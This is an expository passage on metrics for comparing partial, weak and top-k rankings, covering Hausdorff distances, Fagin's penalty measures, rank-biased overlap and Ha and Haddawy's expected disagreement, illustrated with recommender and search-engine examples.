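The Hausdorff distance is a metric on partial orders. It is symmetric by definition, and an order is at distance zero from itself because each completion appears in both sets being compared. For the triangle inequality, let x be any completion of A. Some completion y of B is within H(A, B) of x, and some completion z of C is within H(B, C) of y. The Kendall distance from x to z is therefore at most H(A, B) + H(B, C). The same argument works starting from any completion of C.

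The remaining step is to show that different partial orders have different sets of completions. If a partial order doesn't put a above b, it has a completion with b above a, because either the order ranks them that way or the pair is unranked and adding "b above a" creates no cycle. A partial order therefore puts a above b exactly when all its completions do, so the completions determine the order. If A and B differ, at least one linear order is a completion of only one of them, and it is at a distance of at least 1 from every completion of the other.

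This argument would work for any metric on linear orders, not just the Kendall distance. In *Metric Methods for Analyzing Partially Ranked Data*, Critchlow (1985) extended six distances on linear orders to incomplete rankings in two ways, one of which used the Hausdorff distance. These are the same six distances that Dora's and Emil's rankings illustrated. The extended metrics stay neutral between items. The chapter *Metrics on Partially Ranked Data* (1985) gives the example of judges who each rank their three favourites from five flavours of ice cream.

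Suppose two judges each rank their top three of five items, a to e. The first ranks a, b, c and the second ranks a, b, d. The first judge's completions are abcde and abced, and the second's are abdce and abdec. The Hausdorff distance between these two sets is 2 with the Kendall distance, 4 with the footrule and 1 with the Cayley distance, so the choice of metric on linear orders still matters when the orders are incomplete.

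Using only one of the two directions in the definition gives a measure that *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (2023) classes as a pseudoquasimetric, so it can be asymmetric and can give zero to different orders. For example, the distance from abc to "a above b" is 0, because abc is a completion of "a above b". The distance from "a above b" to abc is 2, because "a above b" also has the completion cab, which is at distance 2 from abc.

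### A formula for weak orders

On weak orders, nobody has to list completions to find the Hausdorff distance. Let D be the number of reversed pairs, U_A the number of pairs that A ties and B ranks, and U_B the number that B ties and A ranks. Bansal and Fernández-Baca give Fagin's formula

H(A, B) = D + max(U_A, U_B).

The completion of A farthest from B breaks A's ties in the opposite order to B's rankings, which reverses all U_A pairs. The nearest completion of B then breaks B's ties to match, so pairs tied in B add nothing, whether or not A also ties them. The total is D + U_A. Starting from B gives D + U_B, and the Hausdorff distance is the larger total.

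If we average the two totals instead, we get D + ½(U_A + U_B), which is the measure with p = 1/2. *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* uses this average as its metric on weak orders. For two top k lists of the same length over the same items, the average and the maximum are equal, because both lists leave the same number of items at the bottom and so have the same number of tied pairs. For example, the ice cream judges reverse c and d, and each ranks one pair that the other leaves tied, so both measures give 2.

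The Hausdorff distance between any two weak orders is at least the distance with p = 1/2 and at most twice that distance. *Comparing and aggregating rankings with ties* proves that several metrics on weak orders are within constant multiples of each other in this way.

The guarantee does not extend to partial orders. With ten films and p = 1/2, the distance between the empty order and the order "a above b" is 0.5, because only the second order ranks that pair. But the completions of the empty order include rankings with b first and a last. Getting a above b in such a ranking takes at least nine swaps of neighbours, because a or b has to pass each of the other eight films before a and b can pass each other. The Hausdorff distance is therefore 9. With n items it is n − 1, while the distance with p = 1/2 stays at 0.5.

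This is a serious drawback for sparse records. Answering a single question puts a user's record at distance 9 from the empty record, out of a possible 45, although the answer settles only one pair. The Hausdorff distance depends on the completion farthest from the other record's completions, even if few completions are that far away.

### Bounds on a hidden ranking

When one of the two orders is linear, the nearest-completion distance is simply the distance from it to the closest completion of the other order, and the Hausdorff distance is the distance to the farthest. If gaps in a person's record mean missing information, as they do for Carla, these two numbers are exact lower and upper bounds on the distance between that person's real ranking and the other person's.

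Carla's record puts a above b and c. Its nearest-completion distance from Dora's abc is 0 and its Hausdorff distance is 1, so Carla either agrees with Dora completely or reverses one pair. Someone whose record says only "a above b" is at a distance of at least 2 and at most 3 from Emil. A recommender could use such bounds to decide whom to ask more questions. If one candidate's upper bound is below another's lower bound, further answers can't change which of the two is closer.

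The bounds are also linked, because a completion agrees with a linear order L on exactly the pairs where it disagrees with the opposite of L. Its distances from L and from the opposite of L therefore add up to the number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2, and the completion farthest from L is the one nearest to the opposite of L. For "a above b" and bca, the opposite of bca is acb. Since acb is a completion, the smallest distance from acb to a completion is 0, and the Hausdorff distance from bca is 3 − 0 = 3.

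### The cost of computing them

For two weak orders, Brandenburg and colleagues compute both distances in O(n log n) time, so the work grows little faster than the number of items. Bansal and Fernández-Baca's method takes O(n log b) time, where b is the number of buckets in the order with fewer. They mention hotels scored from 0 to 5, which fall into at most six buckets. Checking every pair of a million hotels would take nearly 500 billion comparisons. Their method instead merges the buckets of one ranking step by step, as in a standard sorting algorithm, and counts how many items each item passes. To count the one-sided ties, it counts the pairs in each bucket and subtracts those also tied in the other ranking.

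Distances are much harder to compute for partial orders, even when the other order is linear. Brandenburg and colleagues proved that deciding whether the nearest-completion distance is at most a given number is NP-complete, so it is as hard in general as finding a Kendall consensus. For the Hausdorff distance, the same question is coNP-complete. A "no" is easy to verify from a single completion that is too far away, but verifying a "yes" requires ruling out all such completions.

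The difficulty comes from cycles like the one in Emil's example. To find the nearest completion, one can draw an arrow for each pair, following the partial order where it ranks the pair and the linear order where it doesn't. If the arrows contain no cycle, they are the nearest completion. Otherwise one has to remove the cycles by reversing as few of the linear order's arrows as possible, and each reversal can break some cycles and create others.

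The proof uses partial orders made up of separate lists of twelve items. Each list is fully ranked, but items in different lists are not ranked against each other. Real records can look like this, for instance if someone ranks twelve comedies and twelve thrillers but never compares a comedy with a thriller. A partial order made up of two such lists has 2,704,156 completions, and one made up of three has about 3.4 quadrillion.

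A program doesn't have to go through every completion. If it builds the ranking from the top down, the amount the next item adds to the distance depends only on which items are already placed, not on their order. Two lists of twelve give only 169 sets of placed items, and three give 2,197. Each further list multiplies the number of sets by 13, so the method becomes impractical when there are many lists. Any partial order on 20 items gives at most about a million sets, which is manageable.

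For larger problems, Brandenburg and colleagues give an algorithm whose answer is at most twice the nearest-completion distance. It adapts a method by van Zuylen and colleagues that guarantees a factor of three for a more general problem. The factor improves to two because the arrows from the linear order can't form a cycle by themselves.

The penalty measure avoids all of this because a program can compute it by going through each pair once, whether the orders are linear, weak or partial, without checking whether the pairs fit together into a ranking.

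Finding a consensus is also harder with partial orders. For two linear orders, either one has the smallest total Kendall distance. For one linear order and one partial order, finding the best linear consensus is NP-complete under the nearest-completion distance and coNP-hard under the Hausdorff distance. For a single partial order, any completion is a best consensus under the nearest-completion distance. Under the Hausdorff distance, the consensus must minimise its distance to the farthest completion, and Brandenburg and colleagues left open how hard it is to find.

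Voters who rank nothing have no effect on a linear consensus under any of these measures, because each adds the same amount to the total for every possible ranking. That amount is 0 under the nearest-completion distance, n(n − 1)/2 under the Hausdorff distance, and pn(n − 1)/2 under the penalty measure. The choice of measure matters much more when a recommender compares users with one another.

Some measures compare partial orders without using penalties or completions. Tibély, Pollner and Palla (2016), in *Partial order similarity based on mutual information*, compare the sets of items below each item in the two orders. Their measure is 1 for identical orders and close to 0 for unrelated ones, is more sensitive to differences near the top, and takes at most O(n³) time. They also describe a distance by Fattore and colleagues that counts the links one must add to or delete from one order's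 diagram to give it the same shape as the other's. This distance ignores which item is in which position, so it would be zero between Dora and Emil, and between any two linear orders of the same length.

### An empty record and a full one

With three films, an empty record could stand for any of six rankings, whose Kendall distances from Dora's abc are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. The nearest-completion distance is the smallest of these, the Hausdorff distance is the largest, and a penalty of p = 1/2 gives the average of all six.

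| Orders compared | Nearest completions | p = 1/2 | Hausdorff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty and abc | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Empty and "a above b" | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Empty and empty | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three measures give 0 when both records are empty. The measure with p = 1/2 does so because a pair that neither person ranks adds nothing, and the other two do so because both records have the same set of completions. The Hausdorff distance gives the worst case when one ranking is complete, but not when both records are empty, because one person might still hold abc and the other cba, which are 3 apart.

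## Lists that name different items

Two users of a recommender seldom rate the same films, and two search engines may return pages that barely overlap. Distances for ratings usually leave missing items out, because a person may not have seen a film they didn't rate, and we can't tell from its absence how they would rank it. Distances for top k lists usually put missing items at the bottom, since a film missing from a list of someone's ten favourites ranks below all ten.

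### Comparing only the shared items

The simplest remedy is to compare two people only on the items that both have rated. Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues (1994), in *GroupLens*, did this for readers of online news. They computed Pearson's correlation, including each reader's average rating, over only the articles that both readers had rated. They also kept separate ratings for each newsgroup, because two people may agree about technical articles but not about jokes. This separation leaves even fewer articles in common for each comparison.

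Ha and Haddawy object that two readers who gave the same rating to the only article they share would count as perfectly alike. Strictly, Pearson's formula gives 0/0 here, because each reader's only rating equals their average. But two shared articles are enough for a perfect correlation, and a distance that counts reversed pairs has the problem even with one shared item, because there is no pair to reverse and the distance is therefore zero.

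Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2002), in *An Empirical Analysis of Design Choices in Neighborhood-Based Collaborative Filtering Algorithms*, tested how much this matters. They took 100,000 ratings by 943 users of MovieLens, a film recommender, hid ten ratings from each user, and predicted them from the ratings of similar users. When users seemed very similar based on three to five films they had both rated, their ratings often predicted each other's badly. Even in the full database of about 80,000 users, few pairs who shared more than 20 films had very high correlations, so a near-perfect correlation usually meant that the pair shared few films.

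The later GroupLens correction scales down correlations based on fewer than 50 shared items, so a pair with few shared items looks neither alike nor opposed. In Herlocker and colleagues' test, cutoffs of 50 and 25 both reduced the prediction error. To their surprise, a cutoff of 10 increased it. They suspect that 10 was too low to catch the worst false matches. Cutoffs above 50 made little difference beyond that of 50.

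They also point out that having seen the same films may itself be a sign of similar taste. If so, the correction helps partly because it favours people with similar viewing habits, and a missing rating is slightly more informative than the method assumes.

Ha and Haddawy describe another remedy, in which Breese and colleagues compare two users on every item that either has rated, using a default rating wherever one user's rating is missing. The same idea works well for top k lists.

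### Axioms for incomplete rankings

A similar problem arises when a panel ranks research proposals and each judge reads only some of them. Suppose the panel chooses the ranking with the smallest total distance from the judges' rankings, and measures each distance over only the proposals that the judge ranked. Escobedo, Yoo and Skolfield (2018) show in *A New Correlation Coefficient for Comparing and Aggregating Non-strict and Incomplete Rankings* that judges who rank more proposals then have too much influence.

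In one example, nine judges compare one pair each. Three put a above b, two put b above c, two put c above d, and two put d above e. A tenth judge ranks all five proposals as equal. The obvious consensus is abcde, which agrees with nine of the ten. But if a tie against a strict ranking counts as half a disagreement, abcde has a total distance of 5, all of it from the tenth judge, who tied ten pairs. A five-way tie is at distance 0.5 from each of the other nine judges, so its total distance is only 4.5, and it beats abcde.

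Moreno-Centeno and Escobedo (2016), in *Axiomatic aggregation of incomplete rankings*, avoid this by dividing by the number of shared pairs. If two people share s items, and K is the distance between their orders on those items, the distance is

K / [s(s − 1)/2],

or 0 if s is less than 2. In the example, the total for abcde falls to 0.5 and the total for the five-way tie stays at 4.5.

They proved that only this distance meets their axioms. Several of the axioms, including symmetry, neutrality between items and the irrelevance of agreed segments, come from Kemeny and Snell. Under another, only shared items count. The scaling axiom sets the distance to 0 exactly when two people agree completely on the shared items, and to 1 exactly when they rank those items in opposite orders without ties.

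A weaker condition replaces the triangle inequality. The inequality needs to hold only after all three orders are cut down to the items that all three people ranked, with equality exactly when the middle order lies between the other two.

The full triangle inequality would be impossible to meet. Dora ranks three films abc, Emil ranks them bca, and Ivo ranks only two of them, b above c. Ivo agrees with both Dora and Emil on those two, so his distance from each is 0, but the distance between Dora and Emil is 2/3. The weaker axiom compares all three people on b and c alone, where they all agree. It therefore doesn't limit the distance between Dora and Emil over all three films, and a program can't use it to form clusters or to skip candidates in a search.

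Measuring distance only on the items two lists share does little harm when the task is to find a consensus, because the consensus covers every item and so includes everything each judge ranked. It does much more harm when a recommender compares users, because two people who ranked no films in common are at distance 0 and count as a perfect match.

Dividing by the number of pairs can also be unfair in the other direction. Suppose nine judges rank five proposals abcde, and a tenth compares only a and b, putting b first. The ranking abcde has a total distance of 1, all from the tenth judge. The ranking bacde reverses one of ten pairs for each of the other nine, so it wins with a smaller total of 0.9. The tenth judge outvotes the other nine on a and b because every judge has the same overall influence, and a judge who ranks only two items puts all of it on one pair.

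Escobedo and colleagues have another reason for dividing by only the shared pairs. An older coefficient by Emond and Mason divides by all pairs, so a ranking of two items out of three has a correlation of only 1/3 with itself, and a ranking of three out of four has 1/2. (The paper gives 1/4 for the second case, but three of the six pairs are ranked.) Escobedo and colleagues consider this a fault and scale the coefficient so that every ranking has a correlation of 1 with an exact copy. Ha and Haddawy want the opposite for the records of two different users.

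### Top k lists

Fagin and colleagues wanted to compare the first page of results from different search engines. Nobody knows how many pages the engines could have returned, so there is no fixed set of items to rank. They therefore compared two top k lists over the items that appear on at least one of them, and treated an item missing from one list as ranked below every item on that list. Each pair of items falls under one of four cases.

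- Both items are on both lists. The pair adds 1 if the lists rank it in opposite ways and 0 otherwise.
- Both items are on one list and only one of them is on the other. The other list implicitly ranks its own item higher, so the pair adds 0 if the first list agrees and 1 if it doesn't.
- Each list has one of the items and lacks the other. The lists disagree, so the pair adds 1.
- Both items are on one list and neither is on the other. The pair adds the penalty p, from 0 to 1.

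When lists can name different items, no value of the penalty p gives a metric, although a penalty of at least 1/2 does on a fixed set of items. Suppose three people each name their two favourite films, in order, and the lists are ab, ac and cd. The lists ab and ac disagree only over b and c, so the distance between them is 1. The distance between ac and cd is 2, because the second list puts both c and d above a. The lists ab and cd have no films in common, so each of a and b conflicts with each of c and d, which adds 4, and the pairs {a, b} and {c, d} add p each. The distance from ab to cd is therefore 4 + 2p, which is more than the total of 3 through ac and violates the triangle inequality.

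The inequality fails because the set of items changes from one comparison to the next. Film d is on neither ab nor ac, so it is ignored when we compare those two lists. If we compare all three lists over all four films, some pairs involving absent films add to the shorter distances.

| Lists compared | Films on either list | All four films |
|---|---|---|
| ab and ac | 1 | 1 + 2p |
| ac and cd | 2 | 2 + 2p |
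| ab and cd | 4 + 2p | 4 + 2p |

In the last column, the detour has length 3 + 4p. This is at least 4 + 2p exactly when p is at least 1/2, which is the same threshold as before.

Using only the films on either list also affects a list's distance from itself. With p = 1/2, Fagin and colleagues' measure is the average Kendall distance over all ways of adding each list's missing films below it. Two copies of ab have no missing films, so their distance is 0. If the average covered all four films, c and d could come in either order below each copy, and the copies would be half a disagreement apart on average.

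Dividing the number of reversed pairs by the number of pairs that both lists rank, as Moreno-Centeno and Escobedo do for incomplete rankings, doesn't restore the triangle inequality. Fagin and colleagues show this with the top 4 lists abcd, abef and efgh. The share of reversed pairs is 4/13 between abcd and abef and 8/13 between abef and efgh. These add up to 12/13, which is less than the share of 1 between abcd and efgh.

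The penalty measure can still be informative. Fagin and colleagues used it, with p = 0 and scaled to run from 0 to 1, to compare the top 50 results of seven search engines for 750 real queries. Most pairs of engines were about 0.8 or more apart on average, but the competitors AOL Search and MSN Search were only 0.28 apart. Both got some of their data from a company called Inktomi. HotBot did too, but it was more than 0.5 from each of them, and Fagin and colleagues infer that it probably ranked the pages quite differently.

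### A fixed place for absent items

The footrule can compare lists that name different items if every absent item gets the same fixed place below the last place on the list. For top 2 lists, place 3 is a natural choice. From ab to ac, films b and c each move one place, so the distance is 2. From ac to cd, a moves two places and c and d move one each, so the distance is 4. From ab to cd, a and c move two places each and b and d move one each, so the distance is 6, which equals the sum of the first two distances.

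This measure is always a metric. An item on neither list has the same fixed place in both, so including it doesn't change the distance. We can therefore compare any three lists over all the items that appear on at least one of them. Each item then has a numbered place in every list. The triangle inequality holds for the differences between these numbers, so it also holds for the sum of those differences.

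Missing items must be given the same place in every comparison. If we instead add each list's missing items below it, one after another, the footrule distances between the three lists become 2, 4 and 8, whatever order we add them in. The triangle inequality then fails, since 8 is more than 2 + 4. For top 2 lists, this method gives the same distances as using place 3 for missing films when two lists share one film and place 3.5 when they share none.

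Fagin and colleagues suggest another test for choosing between the measures. The distance between two lists with the same items in opposite order should be about halfway between the distance for identical lists and the distance for lists with no items in common. The distances for top 10 lists are as follows.

| Measure | Same items, reversed | Nothing in common | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty p = 0 | 45 | 100 | 0.45 |
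| Penalty p = 1/2 | 45 | 145 | 0.31 |
| Footrule, absent items at place 11 | 50 | 110 | 0.45 |

By this test p = 0 is better than p = 1/2, whereas p = 1/2 was better for incomplete records on a fixed set of items. There, p = 0 put an empty record at distance zero from every other record. A top 10 list can't be empty, and if two such lists name different items, each has an item that the other lacks. That pair of items adds 1 to the distance whatever p is, so two different lists are never at distance zero.

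### Near metrics

The penalty measure fails the triangle inequality, but only to a limited extent. Fagin and colleagues make this precise with two definitions, which they prove equivalent. Both definitions apply to a measure d that is symmetric, never negative, and zero exactly when two lists are identical.

One is the *relaxed polygonal inequality*. There is a constant c such that, for every chain of lists from x to z, however long,

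d(x, z) ≤ c · [d(x, y₁) + d(y₁, y₂) + … + d(yₙ, z)].

The other is that d stays within constant factors of a metric m:

m(x, z) ≤ d(x, z) ≤ c · m(x, z).

The same constant c works in both. The polygonal inequality follows from the bounds on d and the triangle inequality for m. The distance d(x, z) is at most c · m(x, z), and m(x, z) is at most the sum of m along the chain. That sum is at most the sum of d along the chain, since m never exceeds d.

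For the other direction, we construct a metric m from d. Let m(x, z) be the length, measured by d, of the shortest chain from x to z, or the greatest lower bound of the chain lengths if no chain is shortest. The direct step from x to z is itself a chain, so m never exceeds d. By the polygonal inequality, every chain from x to z has length at least d(x, z)/c, so d is at most c · m.

The function m is a metric. It is symmetric because we can follow any chain backwards, and m(x, x) is 0 because d(x, x) is 0. If x and z differ, m(x, z) is at least d(x, z)/c, which is above zero. The triangle inequality holds because joining a chain from x to y with a chain from y to z gives a chain from x to z, so the shortest chain from x to z can't be longer than the two together.

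For top k lists, the footrule with absent items at place k + 1 can serve as the metric. If F is this footrule and K is the penalty measure, combining Fagin and colleagues' bounds gives

F/2 ≤ K ≤ 2(1 + p)F.

The penalty distance between two lists is therefore never more than 4(1 + p) times the length of any chain between them, however long the lists are. With p = 0 this factor is 4, though in the example of ab, ac and cd the distance is only 4/3 times the length of the chain. These bounds were not optimized.

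The bounds also help in finding a consensus, a task that is NP-hard under the penalty measure. Under F, the task is an assignment problem that a program can solve quickly, and the solution has a total penalty distance of at most 4(1 + p) times the minimum.

A relaxed triangle inequality, which covers only chains of two steps, would not be enough. Take the numbers from 0 to 1 and let d(x, y) = (x − y)². If u and v are the two steps of a detour, then

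(u + v)² ≤ 2u² + 2v²,

because the right side minus the left is (u − v)². So the direct distance is never more than twice the length of a two-step detour. But if we go from 0 to 1 in n equal steps, each has length 1/n², and the total is 1/n. The direct distance is 1, which is n times as much. Since n can be as large as we like, no constant works for all chains, and by the theorem no metric stays within constant factors of d.

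Squared rank differences have the same defect. When the top item of a list of n moves to the bottom, the direct distance is n/2 times the sum of the distances for the neighbour swaps that take it there. Some constant works for each list length, but it must grow with the length. Fagin and colleagues therefore call a measure on top k lists a near metric only if one constant works for every k.

### Rank-biased overlap

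A search engine's results don't really end after ten items, and readers pay less attention the further down they go. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, designed *rank-biased overlap* for such lists. For each depth d, let A(d) be the share of the top d items that two lists have in common. The measure averages these shares, with less weight on greater depths:

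RBO = (1 − q) · [A(1) + q·A(2) + q²·A(3) + …].

The number q, between 0 and 1, is the chance that a reader who has looked at one item goes on to the next. RBO is 1 for identical infinite lists and 0 for lists with no items in common.

With q = 0.9, swapping the top two items of a list lowers A(1) from 1 to 0 and changes nothing else, so the similarity between the old and new lists is 0.9. Swapping the fourth and fifth items lowers only A(4), from 1 to 3/4, so the similarity is about 0.98. In the ranking of cities to live in, swapping Melbourne with Vienna would therefore lower the similarity more than five times as much as swapping Toronto with Calgary.

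On unending lists without ties, 1 − RBO is a metric, by an argument that Fagin and colleagues gave for a similar measure. At each depth, 1 − A(d) is the number of items in only one of the two top d sets, divided by 2d. This term satisfies the triangle inequality for the same reason as the Kemeny distance, and so does any sum of such terms with positive weights, including 1 − RBO. Two different lists have different top d sets at the first depth where their items differ, so their distance is above zero. Items on neither list add nothing to the distance, as with the fixed-place footrule.

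Ties complicate this because Corsi and Urbano found that a tie can have two meanings, and the distance depends on which is correct. Suppose two identical lists both tie their top two items. If the items really share a place, the distance is 0. If each tie stands for an unknown order, the distance with q = 0.9 is 0 when the two orders match and 0.1 when they are opposite, with an average of 0.05 if both orders are random. Chládek (2025) studies this uncertainty in terms of probabilities in a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *A Probabilistic Account of the Uncertainty Due to Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*. In another Delft thesis, *Extending Rank-Biased Overlap (RBO) to Relevance Profiles*, Houben (2025) adapts the measure to lists that also give each item a relevance value, which ordinary RBO ignores.

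In practice, we see only the first k items of an unending list. Suppose two search engines return the same ten pages in the same order. Then A(d) is 1 down to depth 10. In the worst case, the engines share no other pages, and A(d) is 10/d below that depth. With q = 0.9, the similarity is therefore at least about 0.86. This lower bound is 0.41 for identical lists of two pages and 0.999 for identical lists of 50.

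Webber and colleagues also define a single estimate, which assumes that the lists keep overlapping at the rate seen at the last visible depth. For identical visible lists, this estimate is 1. With ten pages visible, the distance between the two engines' full rankings could still be anything from 0 to 0.14. Two copies of the same ranking would show the same visible pages, but the distance between them would be exactly 0.

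## The expected disagreement between two partly known users

When two users' rankings are only partly recorded, the distance between their full rankings could have several values. The smallest is the distance between the closest completions of the two records. Ha and Haddawy instead take the average, treating all completions of a record as equally likely.

### How the measure works

For two users with incomplete records of the same items, the procedure is as follows.

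1. Draw a completion of the first user's record at random.
2. Independently, draw a completion of the second user's record.
3. Draw a pair of different items.
4. Check whether the two completions rank the pair in opposite ways.

The *expected disagreement* is the chance that they do. (Ha and Haddawy call it the "probabilistic distance".) Multiplying it by the number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2, gives the average Kendall distance between the completions:

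E(A, B) = average of K(x, y), over all completions x of A and y of B.

Most of the examples below use E, since it counts pairs and is easy to compare with the other distances.

In their 2003 paper, Ha and Haddawy draw the two items independently, so the same item can be drawn twice, which counts as no conflict. The distance between Dora's abc and Emil's bca is therefore 4/9 instead of 2/3, and the largest possible distance is 1 − 1/n instead of 1. They accept this because the same definition then covers lotteries, which are infinite in number, so the chance of drawing the same one twice is zero.

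They weight all completions equally to assume as little as possible about the users. Anything more an analyst knows about a user would rule out completions, not make some likelier than others. They leave open how a distance should account for people rating mostly films they expected to like.

### Complete orders

A linear order's only completion is itself, so E between two linear orders is the Kendall distance. Ha and Haddawy prove that their measure is a metric on all weak orders, with a pair tied in one order and strictly ranked in the other counting as a full conflict, as in the penalty measure with p = 1.

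The penalty measure is a metric whenever p is at least 1/2. The triangle inequality is easy to see when p = 1, because if two orders conflict on a pair, a third order can't agree with both of them on that pair.

### Incomplete orders

Three of the requirements survive when the records are partial orders. Symmetry is immediate, because swapping the users does not change the average.

For the triangle inequality, draw completions x, y and z of A, B and C independently. Whatever the draw,

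K(x, z) ≤ K(x, y) + K(y, z).

Averaging both sides gives E(A, C) ≤ E(A, B) + E(B, C), so E also satisfies the triangle inequality.

Distinguishability of non-identicals also holds. E(A, B) is an average of nonnegative distances, so it is zero only if all of them are zero, which requires every completion of A to equal every completion of B. Each record then has only one completion, the same for both, so A and B are the same linear order.

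Indistinguishability of identicals fails for every incomplete record. If A has m completions, two independent draws from them differ with probability 1 − 1/m, which is at least 1/2 when m is 2 or more. Two different completions order at least one pair oppositely, so the self-distance E(A, A) is at least 1/2. Carla's record, which lacks only the order of b and c, has a self-distance of exactly 1/2.

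The measure is therefore a metametric. The self-distance is positive because the two completions are drawn independently, as if the second copy belonged to someone else. Ha and Haddawy consider this desirable when the records do belong to different users. In *Case-Based Preference Elicitation*, Ha and colleagues had counted staying a metric on partial orders among the measure's advantages, but Ha and Haddawy corrected this in another paper the same year.

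### A record that is nearer to another order than to its own copy

The record "a above b" on three films has the completions abc, acb and cab. The Kendall distances between them are as follows.

| | abc | acb | cab |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| acb | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| cab | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Two users with this record can have any of nine combinations of orders. The distances for these combinations add up to 8, so the self-distance, which is their average, is 8/9 of a pair. Dividing by the three pairs gives the chance that the two users disagree on a randomly chosen pair, which is 8/27, or about 30%.

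A user with the full ranking acb has only one completion, so we average over one column. The record's distance to acb is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3, and its distance to either abc or cab is 1. The record is therefore closer to acb than to an exact copy of itself.

Every incomplete record has at least one completion that is as near to it as its own copy, or nearer, because its self-distance is the average of its distances to its completions. Here those distances are 1, 2/3 and 1, so one completion is strictly nearer than the copy. The measure is therefore not a partial metric, since a partial metric never puts an order farther from itself than from another order.

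With p = 1/2, the penalty measure puts all three completions at distance 1 from the record, because it counts each unranked pair as half a disagreement. The expected disagreement also uses the pairs that the user did rank. If a beats b, a is likely to be near the top, and two of the three completions put it above c. Two of the three also put c above b, so the order acb has the more likely ranking of both pairs.

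Read strictly, Ha and Haddawy's definition includes completions with ties. Including them gives five completions and changes the numbers but not the pattern. If a tie against a strict ranking counts as a full conflict, the self-distance is 1.12, the distance to acb is 0.8, and the distances to abc and cab are each 1.2.

### Difference and uncertainty

The measure can also be worked out one pair at a time. Let p be the share of A's completions that put a above b, and q the share of B's. The chance that two independent draws conflict on this pair is

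p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = (p − q)² + p(1 − p) + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right measures how far the two records point in different directions. The other two measure how uncertain each record is by itself. Adding up over all pairs gives

E(A, B) = Σ(p − q)² + ½E(A, A) + ½E(B, B).

The record "a above b" has an expected disagreement of 8/9 with a copy of itself, because the difference is zero but the record's uncertainty of 4/9 counts twice. Its expected disagreement with acb is 6/9, because the difference is 2/9 and the uncertainty counts only once. When a recommender looks for a new user's closest match, the new user's uncertainty adds the same amount to every candidate's distance. The candidates' own uncertainty adds more for sparse records than for full ones, so a candidate with a sparse record has to agree better to come first.

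For a user who has ranked nothing, p is 1/2 on every pair, so the chance of a conflict is 1/2 whatever q is. That user is therefore the same distance from everyone, including another user who has ranked nothing, and so can't become everyone's closest match, as they would if only known conflicts counted.

Ha and Haddawy saw this in an early test with ten graduate students, whose complete preferences over 50 films they had collected in interviews. They treated one student's preferences as unknown and revealed the answers step by step. At the start, the student's record was equally far from all ten stored records. As answers were added, the set of closest matches shrank until it contained only records with the student's own ranking. The order of the questions mattered a great deal, because one answer about genre can settle 625 pairs if half the films are action films and half are dramas.

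### Sampling the completions

Each share p is the number of completions that put a above b, divided by the total number of completions. Graham Brightwell and Peter Winkler proved in 1991 that counting completions is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting the solutions of a logic problem for which even finding one solution can be hard. Ha and Haddawy therefore estimate the measure from a sample of completions.

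Drawing a completion so that all are equally likely is not trivial either. The method uses a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the current state, designed by Russ Bubley and Martin Dyer. The chain starts from any completion of the record and repeats these steps.

1. Toss a coin, and on heads do nothing.
2. On tails, pick a place i from 1 to n − 1, with a chance proportional to i(n − i).
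3. Swap the items in places i and i + 1 if the record allows it, and otherwise do nothing.

For "a above b", the chain can move between abc and acb, and between acb and cab. It can't go from abc to bac, because that would put b above a. Each allowed move has a chance of 1/4 in either direction. Because every move is as likely as its reverse and the chain can reach every completion, all completions become equally likely in the long run. Without the coin toss, a chain on an empty record would reverse exactly one pair at every step, so the number of pairs ordered differently from the start would alternate between odd and even.

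Bubley and Dyer's chain takes on the order of n³ log(n/ε) steps, where ε is the largest acceptable error in the probability of any event. It picks places near the middle of the list most often, and with ten items a swap in the middle is almost three times as likely as one at either end. An older chain by Karzanov and Khachiyan picks all places equally often, and its bound grows like n⁵ log n.

One then draws k pairs of completions, each with one completion per user, and averages the Kendall distances within the pairs. Let v be the variance of these distances divided by the square of their mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, k = cv/t² pairs are enough to bring the estimate within a fraction t of the true value with probability at least 1 − 1/c. For the self-distance of "a above b", v is about 0.69, so 1,375 pairs are enough to keep the error below 10% with 95% probability. Long lists take far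 fewer pairs. For two empty records of 100 films, v is 0.0046, so ten pairs are enough.

Sampling is unnecessary for many real records, such as when a user has sorted m films into buckets like "like", "OK" and "dislike" and left the other films unrated. For two films in the same bucket, or two unrated films, each order has probability 1/2. An unrated film is equally likely to fall into any of the m + 1 gaps before, between and after the rated ones, so it ranks above a rated film of average rank r with probability r/(m + 1). These values give p and q for every pair, and the exact distance can be computed in one pass through the pairs. With five films in each of the three buckets, an unrated film ranks above a liked film with probability 3/16, an OK film with probability 8/16 and a disliked film with probability 13/16. The measure thus treats an unrated film as average, which is too generous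 if people avoid films they expect to dislike.

### Two methods that give identical records zero

Ha and Haddawy also considered averaging each item's rank over all completions of a record, then applying the footrule or the Euclidean distance to the average ranks of two records. Identical records are then at distance zero. This distance is only a pseudometric on partial orders, although they state that it is a metric. For example, suppose one record has a above b and c above d, and another has a above d and c above b. In both, a and c have an average rank of 5/3 and b and d have 10/3, so the distance is zero although the records have no ranked pair in common. Computing average ranks is #P-complete, as is computing the expected disagreement.

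*Distances Between Partial Preference Orderings* (Dezert, Shekhovtsov and Sałabun, 2024) avoids completions by representing missing information with belief functions, which can assign belief to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. All the belief goes to the known ranking if a pair is ranked, and to the set "above, tied or below" if it is unknown. Each pair becomes a list of eight numbers, one for each subset of the three possibilities. The distance between two records is the Euclidean distance between their lists, scaled to run from 0 to 1.

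This is simpler than it looks. Any two lists that differ are equally far apart, so for records of this kind the distance is

√(share of pairs on which the two records differ),

where "unknown" counts as different from "above". That is the square root of the penalty measure with p = 1, divided by the number of pairs. It is quick to compute, and identical records are at distance zero, but it shares that measure's fault of putting an empty record as far from a linear order as the exact reverse. Keeping "unknown" separate from "tied" does help in describing what the analyst knows.

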